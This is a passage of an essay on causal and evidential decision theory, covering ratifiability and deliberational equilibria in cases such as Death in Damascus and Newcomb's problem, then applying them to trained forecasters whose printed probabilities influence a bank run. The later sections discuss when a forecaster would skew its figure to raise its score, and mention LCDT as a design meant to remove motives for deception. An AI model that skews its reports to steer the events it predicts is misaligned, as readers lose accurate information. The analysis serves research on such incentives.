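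When another round would change nothing, she has reached a deliberational equilibrium.

Many rules would work for the third step. Arntzenius, who takes most of this from Skyrms, imposes two conditions. The rule may raise the credence only of acts whose causal utility exceeds that of the status quo, and it must raise the total credence of all such acts. With two options, credence therefore always moves toward the better one. With three or more, an act better than the status quo may still lose credence to another such act. Skyrms says that dynamics of this kind "seek the good".

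To illustrate the process, suppose the journey to Aleppo lowers the value of going there by 0.1, and let c be the man's credence that he will go. Death's predictions are still right nine times in ten, so the probability that the book names Aleppo is 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c), or 0.1 + 0.8c. This is also the value of staying in Damascus. The value of going is the probability that the book names Damascus, minus 0.1 for the journey, or 0.8 − 0.8c.

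| Credence c in going to Aleppo | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.4375 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

The values are equal when 0.8 − 0.8c = 0.1 + 0.8c, which gives c = 0.4375. Below that point going looks better and c rises, and above it staying looks better and c falls. Suppose the man shifts c by half the difference between the two values in each round. If he starts at 0.1, c moves to 0.37, then 0.424, then 0.435. If he starts at 0.9, it moves to 0.53, then 0.456, then 0.441.

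Large shifts can prevent him from settling. If he moves c by 1.25 times the difference, a credence that starts at 0.1 alternates between 0.1 and 0.775 forever. Armendt (2019) explains in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that in Death in Damascus, a deliberator who adjusts continuously must reach equilibrium without oscillating. One who adjusts in separate steps may oscillate, but will settle if, for example, the steps shrink over time.

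In the Psychopath Button, pushing is worth 10 − 110q, where q is Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath. It equals the value of not pushing when q is 1/11. Since q is 0.9 times his credence that he will push, that credence comes to rest at 10/99, or about 0.101. (Arntzenius prints 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psychopath, but at those credences pushing would still be worth 1, so Johnny would have a reason to move.)

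Certainty of an option is one of Skyrms's equilibria exactly when the option is ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense. When an agent is certain of an option, her status quo is the utility of that option. If the option is ratifiable, no alternative beats the status quo, and her credences don't change. If it is not, some alternative does, and Arntzenius's second condition requires her to move some credence to such an alternative. Skyrms's theory also includes equilibria in which the agent ends up undecided.

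An equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many acts and states and the rule for changing credences is continuous, meaning that small changes in the old credences produce small changes in the new ones. Arntzenius derives this from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that any continuous map from a suitable space of credences to itself leaves some point unmoved. He thinks a perfectly rational agent would be at an equilibrium from the start, since she would never hold the wrong credences, and so would not go through the rounds of deliberation. The dynamics serve to show that an equilibrium exists.

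When several players deliberate about one another, each treats the others' acts as states of the world. Skyrms proved that their deliberational equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game if they all start with the same credences about everybody's acts, treat those acts as independent, and know one another's rules for changing credences. These assumptions are demanding, and independence fails in Death in Damascus, where the man's act is strong evidence of Death's.

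### What it means to end undecided

The man's credence has settled at 0.4375, but he must be in one city or the other by tomorrow. One proposal is to randomise. William Harper pointed out in 1986 that in the version without a travel cost, tossing a fair coin is a ratifiable choice even though neither city is. Paul Weirich had already objected that Death might punish randomisers, for instance by ignoring his appointment book and finding them wherever they are. Armendt cautions more generally that someone who solves a decision problem by giving the agent an extra option has solved a different problem.

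Arntzenius rejects randomising for similar reasons. People rarely have a suitable chance device to hand, and an agent who did would have a continuum of new options, one for every setting of the device. On his account, making a mixed decision just means having certain credences about one's own acts at the end of rational deliberation. The theory then evaluates those credences and does not rate the acts, which he admits "is odd, to say the least". Armendt treats the equilibrium as a tie, in which the man's options look equally good to him and he may pick either one.

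The interpretation matters because the man's prospects depend on it. At equilibrium he values each city at 0.45. But if Death's book correctly predicts where people actually go nine times in ten, he has only a one in ten chance of surviving, whichever city he picks. Choosing by a coin toss that Death could not predict would give him an even chance. So a credence near one half about his own act does not protect him as a random act would, although the causal utilities are much the same.

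Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) builds an objection to causal decision theory on this difference, using a case where the man can pay a small sum to have a random device choose for him. In the version without a travel cost, if the device costs 0.01, using it is worth 0.49. The values of the two cities always add up to 1, so at least one of them is worth 0.5 or more, and a causal decision theorist will never pay. Yet about half of those who pay survive, compared with a tenth of those who don't. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* defends causal decision theory by questioning Death's fantastic predictive power and the inclusion of a costly random device among the options.

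Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that the proposal that deliberation ends in a mixed decision depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities in many of Egan's cases. He tentatively prefers James Joyce's version, which produces a similar process of deliberation.

### When the stable option is a poor one

A ratifiable option may be a bad one. Suppose an agent must take one of three boxes, filled by a predictor who never errs about which box the agent will take. If she foresees box 1, she puts $10 in it and nothing in the others. If she foresees box 2, she puts $90 in it and $100 in box 3. If she foresees box 3, she puts $90 in it and $100 in box 2. An agent who is sure of taking box 2 would do better with box 3, and one who is sure of taking box 3 would do better with box 2, so only box 1 is ratifiable. An agent who insists on a ratifiable option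 therefore gets $10, while one who takes either of the other boxes gets $90.

The deliberational theory handles this better. If the agent is evenly divided between boxes 2 and 3, each is worth $95 to her and box 1 is worth nothing, so she is at an equilibrium. She is also at an equilibrium if she is certain she will take box 1, but Arntzenius requires a rational agent to be at an equilibrium with the highest utility.

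In a 2021 blog post, Schwarz described a harder case. Death's predictions are right only 60 per cent of the time, but Death's sister immediately kills anyone who ends up unsure what to do. It is sensible to just pick one of the cities, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of survival. But neither city is ratifiable, and an agent who deliberates in Skyrms's way will end up unsure and be killed. One possible response is that every option is rationally forbidden in such a case. Schwarz is not sure what to say about it, though he wants a theory that still yields a recommendation when no option is ratifiable.

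Arntzenius would exclude some predictors of this sort. His proof that equilibria exist requires the predictor's behaviour to vary continuously with the agent's credences, and he argues that this is true of any physical system with continuous dynamics. But this helps little here. If the sister merely became more likely to strike as the man's doubt grew, an equilibrium would exist at even odds, where his doubt is greatest and she is most likely to strike.

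In 2019, Jack Spencer and Ian Wells added a safe option to an unstable problem. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has put $100 in box B if she predicted A, $100 in box A if she predicted B, and $50 in each box if she predicted the envelope. Whatever the agent believes about the prediction, the expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more. A causal decision theorist therefore never takes the envelope, and nearly always gets nothing.

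Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replied in 2025 that the envelope appeals to people because of ordinary risk-aversion. Plenty of people would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100. Philosophers who accept such preferences as rational can adopt a version of causal decision theory that allows for them, and those who do not can dismiss the intuition about the envelope as they dismiss other risk-averse intuitions. Solomon suggests that this also makes the Psychopath Button a somewhat weaker objection to causal decision theory. But few people are risk-averse enough to prefer $1 to an even chance of $100, and a $1 envelope would still leave the agent richer than the box she expects the Frustrater to have emptied.

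### Whether instability is a fault

Egan's own argument rested on intuition. In a case called the Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that inclines them to murder and spoils their aim. At first Mary doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would probably hit, and causal decision theory favours shooting. Egan finds it plainly irrational for her to shoot, because she is confident that if she does, it will turn out worse than not shooting.

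Armendt replies that Mary does not expect this while the theory favours shooting. She comes to expect it only once she has concluded from her inclination to shoot that she has the lesion, and by then the causal utility of shooting has fallen below that of refraining. Armendt argues that Egan faults the theory for a recommendation that was right given Mary's earlier beliefs by judging it against her later ones. Joyce gave much the same diagnosis in 2012. He holds that an agent should act only on beliefs that take into account all the available evidence about what her acts would cause, including her own inclinations.

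Ahmed reads causal decision theory as recommending that Johnny push the Psychopath Button. Schwarz responds that it recommends that Johnny become undecided and unsure whether he is a psychopath. Ahmed treats Schwarz's view as an alternative to causal decision theory and thinks it untenable. They therefore disagree partly about whether causal decision theory applies to whatever credences the agent happens to have, or to the credences she has once she has taken account of her own deliberation.

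Arntzenius has no strong intuition about whether Johnny should push. He objects that Johnny can foresee regretting whatever he decides, and holds that a rational person can't foresee this. He argues by analogy that if a friend with your beliefs and tastes learned something you didn't know, and could tell you what to do but not what she had learned, you should follow her advice. Your later self is in the friend's position, so you should not expect to disagree with her. People who do expect to disagree with their later selves can also be exploited. Someone who would pay ten cents today to change Thursday's orange juice to coffee, and knows she will pay ten cents tomorrow to change it back, will lose twenty cents for nothing.

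Evidential decision theory violates the principle in Newcomb's problem. In Arntzenius's small-stakes version, with prizes of $10 and $1 and a 90 per cent reliable predictor, Mary values taking one box at $9 and taking both at $2. She then looks inside the boxes before her choice takes effect. She knows in advance that, whatever she sees, she will wish she had asked for both.

Joyce's version of causal decision theory also has agents deliberate, but he denies that foreseeable regret is a sign of irrationality. In some predicaments, an agent who has weighed all the evidence will regret whatever she does. Arntzenius avoids the regret by counting the credences at the end of deliberation as the decision. But when the man in Damascus mounts his camel, he learns that he is going to Aleppo, the value of going falls to 0, and he wishes he had stayed. Reaching equilibrium only postpones his regret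 until he acts, so Joyce has the stronger case on this point.

Cases like these have led some philosophers to modify causal decision theory and others to reject it. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) recounts these responses and then defends the theory. Ahmed (2010) opposes the theory but argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem does not refute it, neither do Egan's cases. Arntzenius also sees how a causal decision theorist might let Johnny push, since in both problems the act is only evidence of bad news, not a cause of it. Bales (2018) argues in *Intentions and instability* that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are her possible intentions rather than her acts.

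The dynamics have since been applied beyond the cases that inspired them. Adam Elga devised two problems about an agent who is confident that certain deterministic laws hold. In the first, raising her hand is a bet that the laws are true, and keeping it down is a bet that they are false. In the second, a Newcomb problem, she gets a thousand dollars for keeping her hand down, and a separate million if the past and those laws together imply that she raises it. Elga proved, on plausible assumptions, that a causal decision theorist with a single set of prior beliefs cannot raise her hand in the first problem and keep it down in the second, though both acts seem right by her own standards. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) replies that Elga wrongly assumes the agent has the same prior beliefs in both problems at the moment of choice. As the agent leans toward raising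 her hand in one problem and away from it in the other, her credences about the past change in different ways.

Models of deliberation have also revived the hope of reconciling evidential and causal decision theory. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger models a deliberating evidential theorist who is aware of her own beliefs and desires. This awareness, called the "tickle", breaks the correlation between her act and the prediction, so she agrees with the causal theorist about Newcomb's problem. Khan extends the model to unstable problems such as Death in Damascus and finds that, under a plausible specification of the tickle, it gives no resolute answer.

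## How self-consistent forecasts correspond to ratifiable choices

Ratifiability in a choice is the same condition as performative stability in a forecast. Rabinowicz (2012), in *Ratifiability and stability*, describes Jeffrey's maxim as an instruction to make decisions that one can ratify once one has made them. Likewise, a newspaper that prints a self-consistent forecast can stand by the figure after its readers have reacted to it.

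### From options to forecasts

The translation takes the point of view of a forecaster that expects to announce a particular forecast, p₀, and compares it with other candidates.

| Decision theory | Forecasting |
|---|---|
| An option | A candidate forecast p |
| The option that the agent expects to take | The forecast p₀ that the forecaster expects to announce |
| The probability of a state, given that expectation | f(p₀) for the event, 1 − f(p₀) for its absence |
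| The utility of an option to an agent with that expectation | S(p, f(p₀)) |
| A ratifiable option | A self-consistent forecast |

The influence function plays the same role as the conditional probabilities in Jeffrey's theory. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, points out that ratifiability cannot be defined in Leonard Savage's older framework, which gives states probabilities but not probabilities conditional on acts. The usual theory of scoring rules has the same limitation. It holds the event's probability q fixed, so it cannot distinguish a forecast that stays accurate after publication from one that was accurate only before publication.

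Jeffrey's condition also assumes that the act does not influence the state, so a forecaster applying it must treat its announcement as evidence about the event, not as a cause of it. A forecaster that counted its readers' reactions among the effects of its announcement would instead look for the forecast p that maximises the score S(p, f(p)).

### Jeffrey's condition with forecasts put in

For the bank there are two states, a run and no run. Under the quadratic score, announcing p is worth −(1 − p)² if there is a run and −p² if there is not. A forecaster that is sure of announcing p₀ gives these states the probabilities f(p₀) and 1 − f(p₀), so the expected value of announcing p is

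−[f(p₀)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p₀))p²] = S(p, f(p₀)).

Jeffrey's condition requires that no alternative do better than the option the agent is sure of. With these terms put in, p₀ is ratifiable if, for every p,

S(p₀, f(p₀)) ≥ S(p, f(p₀)).

The ratifiability condition for forecasts is the definition of performative stability. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones, so a forecast is ratifiable if and only if it is self-consistent.

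The encyclopedia article *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* describes Jeffrey's decision-maker as first discarding every unratifiable act and then choosing the best of what is left. In the running example, f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p, a forecaster sure of announcing 0.85 gives the event a probability of 0.745. It values announcing 0.85 at −0.201 and announcing 0.745 at −0.190, so 0.85 is unratifiable. Only 0.7 is left after the first step.

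### Credence spread over many forecasts

Skyrms's agents can also reach equilibrium while still undecided, like the man in Damascus. Strictly proper scoring rules prevent forecasters from doing the same. Otherwise, there would be equilibria of deliberation that match no self-consistent forecast.

Suppose the forecaster has credence c₁ that it will announce p₁, credence c₂ that it will announce p₂, and so on. Its probability for the event is then the average

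q̄ = c₁f(p₁) + c₂f(p₂) + …

The expected score is linear in the event's probability, so announcing p has expected score S(p, q̄). Because the rule is strictly proper, q̄ is the only forecast that maximizes this score.

For the quadratic score, Skyrms's status quo, the credence-weighted average value of the forecasts in play, is

−[c₁(p₁ − q̄)² + c₂(p₂ − q̄)² + …] − q̄(1 − q̄).

Announcing q̄ is worth −q̄(1 − q̄), so it beats the status quo by the quantity in square brackets, the average squared distance between q̄ and the forecasts that have some credence. That quantity is zero only if all the credence is on q̄. Otherwise q̄ beats the status quo, and deliberation must shift some credence toward forecasts that do. At an equilibrium, then, the forecaster is certain that it will announce q̄. Its probability for the event is therefore f(q̄), so q̄ = f(q̄) and the forecast is self-consistent.

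Conversely, a forecaster certain of a self-consistent forecast p* gives the event probability p*. Given that probability, no forecast has a higher expected score than p*, so the forecaster's credences don't change. The argument also works for more than two outcomes and for any other strictly proper rule, though the size of the advantage depends on the rule. Arntzenius states his theory for finitely many acts and a forecaster has infinitely many, but the argument uses only the requirement that at equilibrium no option beats the status quo.

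Two examples show how strong the pull toward a single forecast is. Suppose the forecaster in the running example is evenly divided between announcing 0.6 and 0.8. The real probability would be 0.67 after the first forecast and 0.73 after the second, which averages 0.7. Although 0.7 is the self-consistent probability, the forecaster is not at equilibrium, because announcing 0.7 has an expected score of −0.21, while 0.6 and 0.8 each have an expected score of −0.22. In the bank example, a forecaster evenly divided between the two self-consistent forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, is even further from equilibrium. It gives a run a probability of 0.5, so each of those forecasts has an expected score of −0.41, compared with −0.25 for a forecast of 0.5.

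### Why Death in Damascus is different

The same reasoning does not help the man in Damascus, who must choose between two cities with no option in between. We can see what strict propriety changes with an event that becomes less likely as the announced probability p rises, where f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. Announcing 1 makes the probability 0.1, and announcing 0 makes it 0.9.

The first case uses the faulty scoring rule that pays p points if the event happens and 1 − p if it does not. Announcing 1 is worth q, and announcing 0 is worth 1 − q. A forecaster sure of announcing 1 values that at 0.1 and announcing 0 at 0.9. If it becomes sure of announcing 0, the two values swap. The man choosing between Aleppo and Damascus faces the same values when Death is right nine times in ten and travel is free. If the forecaster divides its credence equally between announcing 0 and announcing 1, q is 0.5 and every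 announcement is worth 0.5, so it can remain undecided.

If the quadratic score replaces the faulty rule, the even split is no longer an equilibrium, because when the probability is 0.5, announcing 0 or 1 has an expected score of −0.5 and announcing 0.5 has an expected score of −0.25. In the only equilibrium, the forecaster is certain of announcing 0.5, which is self-consistent because 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The man, by contrast, ends with a credence of one half in each of two acts.

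A graph of each option's value against the probability of the state shows why. Each option is a straight line. The lines for the two cities cross at one half, where both options are equally good, and the upper edge of the graph has a corner there. The man's credences settle at that corner. Under a strictly proper rule, every forecast has its own line and exactly one line is highest at each probability, so two forecasts never tie for best. Ties can occur if the forecaster may announce only a few permitted numbers.

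The forecaster therefore avoids the question of what it means to end undecided. It also gets, on average, what it expects at equilibrium. At even odds the man values each city at 0.5, though only one in ten people in his position survives, whereas a forecaster that settles on 0.5 expects a score of −0.25 and would average that over many such events. A self-consistent forecast may not exist, however, and if there is none, the forecaster has no other kind of equilibrium to fall back on.

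The oracle game behaves in the same way. Even if the belief-forming player randomised, the forecasting player's only best reply would be the average of the possible probabilities. The belief-forming player's only best reply to a single forecast p is f(p). So neither player randomises in any Nash equilibrium of the game.

### Retraining as deliberation

Full retraining replaces the current forecast with the best one against the latest outcome probability. If the event has probability f(p) when p is announced, then under a strictly proper scoring rule the forecast after p is f(p). A causal decision theorist who is sure she will announce p, and who thinks she cannot affect the event, also prefers to announce f(p), because she gives the event probability f(p) and uses it to evaluate every announcement.

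Once she has made this choice, she has new evidence, and the comparison begins again. In the running example, the rounds from 0.85 go like this:

| Sure of announcing | Probability of the event | Preferred forecast | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.0110 |
| 0.745 | 0.7135 | 0.7135 | 0.0010 |
| 0.7135 | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.0001 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Each round shrinks the forecast's distance from 0.7 to three tenths of what it was. Starting from 0, the forecast would rise toward 0.7 through 0.49, 0.637 and 0.681.

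Treutlein and Hudson describe the procedure as the two players of the oracle game taking turns to make their best reply. The forecasting player's turn corresponds to the stage in Skyrms's account where the agent evaluates her options and leans toward the better ones, and the other player's turn corresponds to the stage where she adjusts her beliefs about the state to match.

On this view, the disagreement over the Psychopath Button is about how many rounds to run. One round from 0.85 gives a forecast of 0.745, but the event's probability is then 0.7135, so the forecast is closer than before but still wrong. A forecaster that meets Joyce's standard, and takes its own inclinations into account before it acts, announces 0.7.

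Full retraining is a crude form of deliberation, because at each step the agent becomes certain that it will choose whatever currently looks best. If the man in Damascus deliberated like that, he would alternate forever between planning to go to Aleppo and planning to stay. The forecaster in the running example avoids this because its forecast only mildly affects the event.

### The richer one-boxer

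A forecaster that settles on 0.7 earns less than one that announces 0.85, −0.210 against −0.201, just as two-boxers earn less than one-boxers. If those two forecasts were the only ones available, the forecaster's problem would have the structure of Newcomb's:

| | Sure of announcing 0.85 | Sure of announcing 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Announce 0.85 | −0.201 | −0.233 |
| Announce 0.7 | −0.192 | −0.210 |

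Announcing 0.7 scores better within each column and corresponds to taking both boxes. An evidential decision theorist compares the top left cell with the bottom right, which favours 0.85.

The one-boxers' taunt becomes an argument once they add that everyone can see beforehand who will end up richer, so taking both boxes is foreseeably the worse policy. Schwarz notes in a blog post that this is the only argument for one-boxing Ahmed discusses at any length in his book on evidential decision theory. The forecaster's critic can use the same argument. Over a thousand such forecasts, the forecaster that announces 0.85 will finish about nine points ahead of the one that announces 0.7, and anyone who knows f can work this out in advance.

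Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that the million was not available when the two-boxers chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, the irrational will do better. The forecaster who announced 0.7 can similarly reply that the comparison is unfair. The two forecasters face events with probabilities 0.745 and 0.7, and the first is easier to score well on. Had both faced the event with probability 0.745, the one that announced 0.7 would have scored higher.

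In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a fictional two-boxer develop a further answer. She grants that a theory of rational choice ought to connect with long-run riches, but concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates, not how much she ends up with. The quadratic score can be divided in a similar way. The penalty for unpredictability, q(1 − q), depends on the probability the forecaster faces, just as a player's fortune depends mostly on what the predictor put in the box. The penalty for inaccuracy, (p − q)², is what the forecaster loses by not making the most of that probability. A one-boxer gives up a thousand dollars, and the forecaster that announces 0.85 gives up 0.011 points. The honest forecaster gives up nothing, so it does better by this measure. The remedy that Boeken and colleagues propose, scoring only the inaccuracy, would judge forecasters by this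 measure.

Lewis's reply applies poorly to the forecaster in one respect, which is timing. The predictor fills the box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses, but depositors read the newspaper after the forecaster has announced its figure. If the forecast affects what depositors do, the forecaster could have achieved the higher score, and announcing 0.7 would have been a mistake if it wanted only its score. In another respect, the honest forecaster is easier to defend than the two-boxer. The two-boxer wants money and ends up with less of it, but the newspaper never wanted the score for its own sake.

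### Who drew the link

Treutlein and Hudson drew the connection briefly in their post, and Oesterheld and colleagues repeat it in an appendix. Treutlein and Hudson consider an agent that uses causal decision theory to maximise its score. The agent believes that its forecast affects the score directly but is connected to the event's probability only "acausally", meaning without causing it. For such an agent, they write, the only ratifiable decision is a Nash equilibrium of the oracle game. They cite the section on ratifiability in Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*.

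In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves compared several theories of how an agent should choose her beliefs to make them accurate. According to Treutlein and Hudson, a causal theory with deliberation would lead to the equilibria of the oracle game, while an evidential theory would lead to the score-maximising forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues add that Greaves considers individual examples, some involving beliefs about several propositions at once, whereas their own theorems cover general scoring rules and influence functions.

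Treutlein and Hudson prove that the equilibria of the oracle game are the self-consistent forecasts, but they only assert that the decision theories recommend these forecasts. They do not write out Jeffrey's condition, which would have taken one line. They also do not consider a forecaster with credence spread over several forecasts, so they leave open whether the deliberational theory might recommend something other than a single forecast. Closing this gap requires the second use of strict propriety above, that no two forecasts can tie for best.

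There is a related link between learning and ratifiability in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that Bell and colleagues proved a result about this in 2021. They showed that programs that work by estimating the value of each action cannot settle on an unratifiable policy in environments like Newcomb's problem, where the rewards may depend on the program's policy itself. The idea is that a program that settled on a policy would come to estimate its actions' values as they are under that policy, and if another action then looked better, it would switch.

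This result does not carry over directly to the newspaper, because depositors respond to the printed figure, not to the policy that produced it. Treutlein and Hudson note that a program that tried forecasts at random and estimated the score of each would learn S(p, f(p)), and so would favour the forecast with the highest score.

### Where training and deliberation come apart

Training changes the forecast itself, whereas deliberation changes credences about which forecast one will announce. In the running example, suppose a trained forecaster and a deliberator both start at 0.85 and move a tenth of the way toward the best forecast, 0.745. The trained forecaster now announces 0.8395. The deliberator has credence 0.9 that she will announce 0.85 and 0.1 that she will announce 0.745, and may have zero credence that she will announce 0.8395.

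When the influence function is a straight line, this difference hardly matters. The deliberator's average forecast is also 0.8395, and both give the event a probability of about 0.742, so the trained forecast and the average continue to match from round to round. With a curved influence function, they diverge. At the bank, a deliberator evenly divided between 0.1 and 0.9 puts the probability of a run at 0.5, whereas the probability is 0.476 if a trained forecaster announces 0.5. The two processes have the same resting points, because a deliberator at rest is certain of one forecast, which is therefore also her average. But they may take different paths and settle at different resting points.

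Deliberation and training also differ in when forecasts are announced. A deliberator goes through the rounds in her head and then announces one figure. In training on live events, the newspaper prints 0.85, depositors react to it, and the next update uses what they did. Treutlein and Hudson take f(p) to be the agent's own belief in deliberation and the actual distribution of outcomes in training. They see no strict divide, since an agent could use any of the training procedures to make up its mind. But the trained forecaster need not hold any beliefs about its own announcements, and a system with a single adjustable number cannot hold any.

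Small-step training also differs from Jeffrey's test because it uses only the slope of the score near the current forecast, while the test compares the forecast with every alternative. Treutlein and Hudson show that the stop-gradient slope is (f(p) − p)G″(p), where G″(p) is the rate at which the slope of G changes. If G″ is zero at some forecast, training can stall there even though the forecast is wrong. The rule with G(p) = (p − ½)⁴ is strictly proper but has this flaw at one half. If an event has probability 0.9 whatever anyone announces, a forecaster that starts at 0.3 and learns under this rule in small enough steps will approach 0.5 but never pass it. A deliberator sure of announcing 0.5 would see that 0.9 is better. The quadratic score avoids this problem because its G″ is 2 everywhere.

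## In what sense the trained forecaster reasons causally

Since a stop-gradient leads to ratifiable forecasts, it is natural to think that it makes the forecaster reason like a causal decision theorist. The argument has four steps:

1. At each update, training compares alternative forecasts against a single outcome probability, f(p₀), where p₀ is the current forecast.
2. Causal decision theory compares acts against states whose probability does not vary with the act.
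3. Evidential decision theory lets the probability of the states vary with the act.
4. So the forecaster ranks its alternatives as a causal reasoner would, and an evidential reasoner would rank them differently.

In the running example, f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p, a forecaster that announces 0.7 faces a probability of 0.7. Training holds that probability fixed when comparing 0.7 with 0.8, so the two forecasts score −0.21 and −0.22, and training keeps 0.7. An evidential reasoner would pair the forecast of 0.8 with a probability of 0.73, expect a score of −0.202, and prefer 0.8.

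The second step is the weak one. Causal decision theory holds a probability fixed only if the act cannot influence the state. It tells the student to study for her exam because studying changes her chance of passing. It therefore holds the probability of a bank run fixed only if the forecast cannot influence the run. The theory of scoring rules usually assumes that forecasts do not influence the events they predict. Boeken and colleagues trace an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who required that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. Under that assumption, f is flat and a stop-gradient leaves nothing out.

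### A printed figure is a cause

The newspaper's forecast does influence the run. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) uses a version of causal decision theory whose notation makes the consequence easy to see. P(E | A) is the probability of E given that A happens. P(E | do(A)) is the probability of E if someone makes A happen, which cuts A off from its usual causes. In the smoking gene case, P(cancer | smoking) is high, but making a person smoke does not raise her chance of cancer.

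If the editor overruled the forecaster and printed a figure chosen by rolling dice, depositors who didn't know this would react to the figure as usual. So P(run | do(print p)) is f(p), the same as P(run | print p), and the causal and evidential values of announcing p are both S(p, f(p)). Causal and evidential decision theory therefore both recommend the score-maximising forecast, which is 0.85 in the running example. This means a causal reasoner who understood how its readers react would distort its forecasts.

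Treutlein and Hudson avoid this objection because their causal reasoner believes the link is only acausal, but they do not discuss when that belief would be true.

### Readers of the number and readers of the model

The belief is false in some situations and true in others, even when the influence function is the same. Suppose two towns each have a bank, a newspaper and a forecaster, and f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p in both. In the first town, depositors react to the figure they read in the paper. In the second, nobody reads the paper. Depositors have studied the forecaster for years, know what it will announce, and decide what to do with their money before the paper appears.

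Now suppose the forecaster in each town has settled on 0.7, but a typesetter's slip changes the figure.

| Figure printed | First town: probability of a run | First town: score | Second town: probability of a run | Second town: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.700 | −0.210 | 0.700 | −0.210 |
| 0.8 | 0.730 | −0.202 | 0.700 | −0.220 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | −0.201 | 0.700 | −0.233 |

In the second town, the slip lowers the forecaster's score and changes nothing else. Training with a stop-gradient compares these same scores, so the causal description of the forecaster is exact there. In the first town, the slip raises the score, so a causal reasoner would want to print 0.85 on purpose.

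Without slips, nobody could tell the towns apart from records of forecasts and outcomes, because in both towns the probability is f(p) when the forecast is p. Training also runs the same way in both. When an update changes the forecaster, the depositors in the second town learn of the change, so the next round's probability is f at the new forecast, as in the first town. Training therefore produces a forecast of 0.7 in both towns, though causal decision theory recommends 0.85 in one and 0.7 in the other.

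In a town with both kinds of depositor, let c be the part of the slope 0.3 that comes from people who read the figure. A causal reasoner that is sure it will announce p₀ expects that announcing p instead would make the probability f(p₀) + c(p − p₀). Its choice of p is ratifiable when 2(f(p) − p) + c(2p − 1) = 0, which gives p = (0.98 − c)/(1.4 − 2c).

| c | Training with a stop-gradient | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
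|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Only the causal column depends on why the probability varies with the forecast. Whatever the source of that slope, a stop-gradient omits all of it and plain evidential reasoning includes all of it. So the trained forecaster does not make causal decision theory's distinction between causes and correlations.

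Even in the second town, where the causal description fits, an evidential one fits too. Vassend separates naive evidential reasoning from sophisticated versions, which hold fixed whatever produces a misleading correlation. A sophisticated reasoner deciding whether to smoke, for example, holds the gene fixed. Vassend counts Jeffrey's ratifiability among these versions because it has the agent condition on having decided. In the second town, the correlation comes from the forecaster's own settled tendency to announce a certain figure. An evidential reasoner who knew that tendency would give a run the same probability whatever figure was printed, and would agree with the causal reasoner.

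Some causal decision theorists would still recommend 0.85 in the second town. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, gives up the two-boxing he had defended since 1976 and argues that causal decision theory itself supports taking one box. He starts from a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, in which a scientist will pay you $10,000 if at midnight you intend to drink, at noon the next day, a toxin that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scan determines whether you have this intention, and you keep the money even if you don't drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you cannot honestly form the intention. Spohn answers that if you really decide before midnight, your decision causes both the result of the scan and the drinking. He concludes that because the decision to drink has good effects overall, you should make it and carry it out.

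Spohn also treats the agent's decision in Newcomb's problem as a common cause of the prediction and the act. In the second town, the forecaster's tendency causes both the printed figure and the depositors' behaviour. A forecaster that saw itself as choosing that tendency, and not just one day's figure, would choose 0.85. Spohn admits a weakness in his treatment of Newcomb's problem, which requires the agent to have been committed to one box all along, perhaps without ever having thought about it. This is less strange in a trained system, because training has fixed its numbers before anyone asks it about the bank. So the causal description of the second town is exact only for a reasoner that regards the printed figure, and nothing earlier, as its act.

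### Three descriptions of the same forecaster

Most newspaper readers are of the first kind. A forecaster that settles on 0.7 in that case could be a causal reasoner with a false belief, a reasoner that ignores one way of getting a high score, or a system that has no view about causes.

The mistaken reasoner uses causal decision theory but thinks that its figure has no effect on depositors. It can accept that runs are more common when it announces higher figures, and attribute this to some common cause, as with the smoking gene. Its only ratifiable forecast is then 0.7. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes building something similar on purpose. LCDT modifies causal decision theory so that an agent evaluates its acts as if they could not influence other agents' decisions, with the aim of removing any motive for deception. Depositors are agents, so an LCDT forecaster would treat their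 withdrawals as unaffected by its figure. An ordinary false belief to that effect is fragile, though, because if the editor rolled dice for a single day, the results would provide evidence against it.

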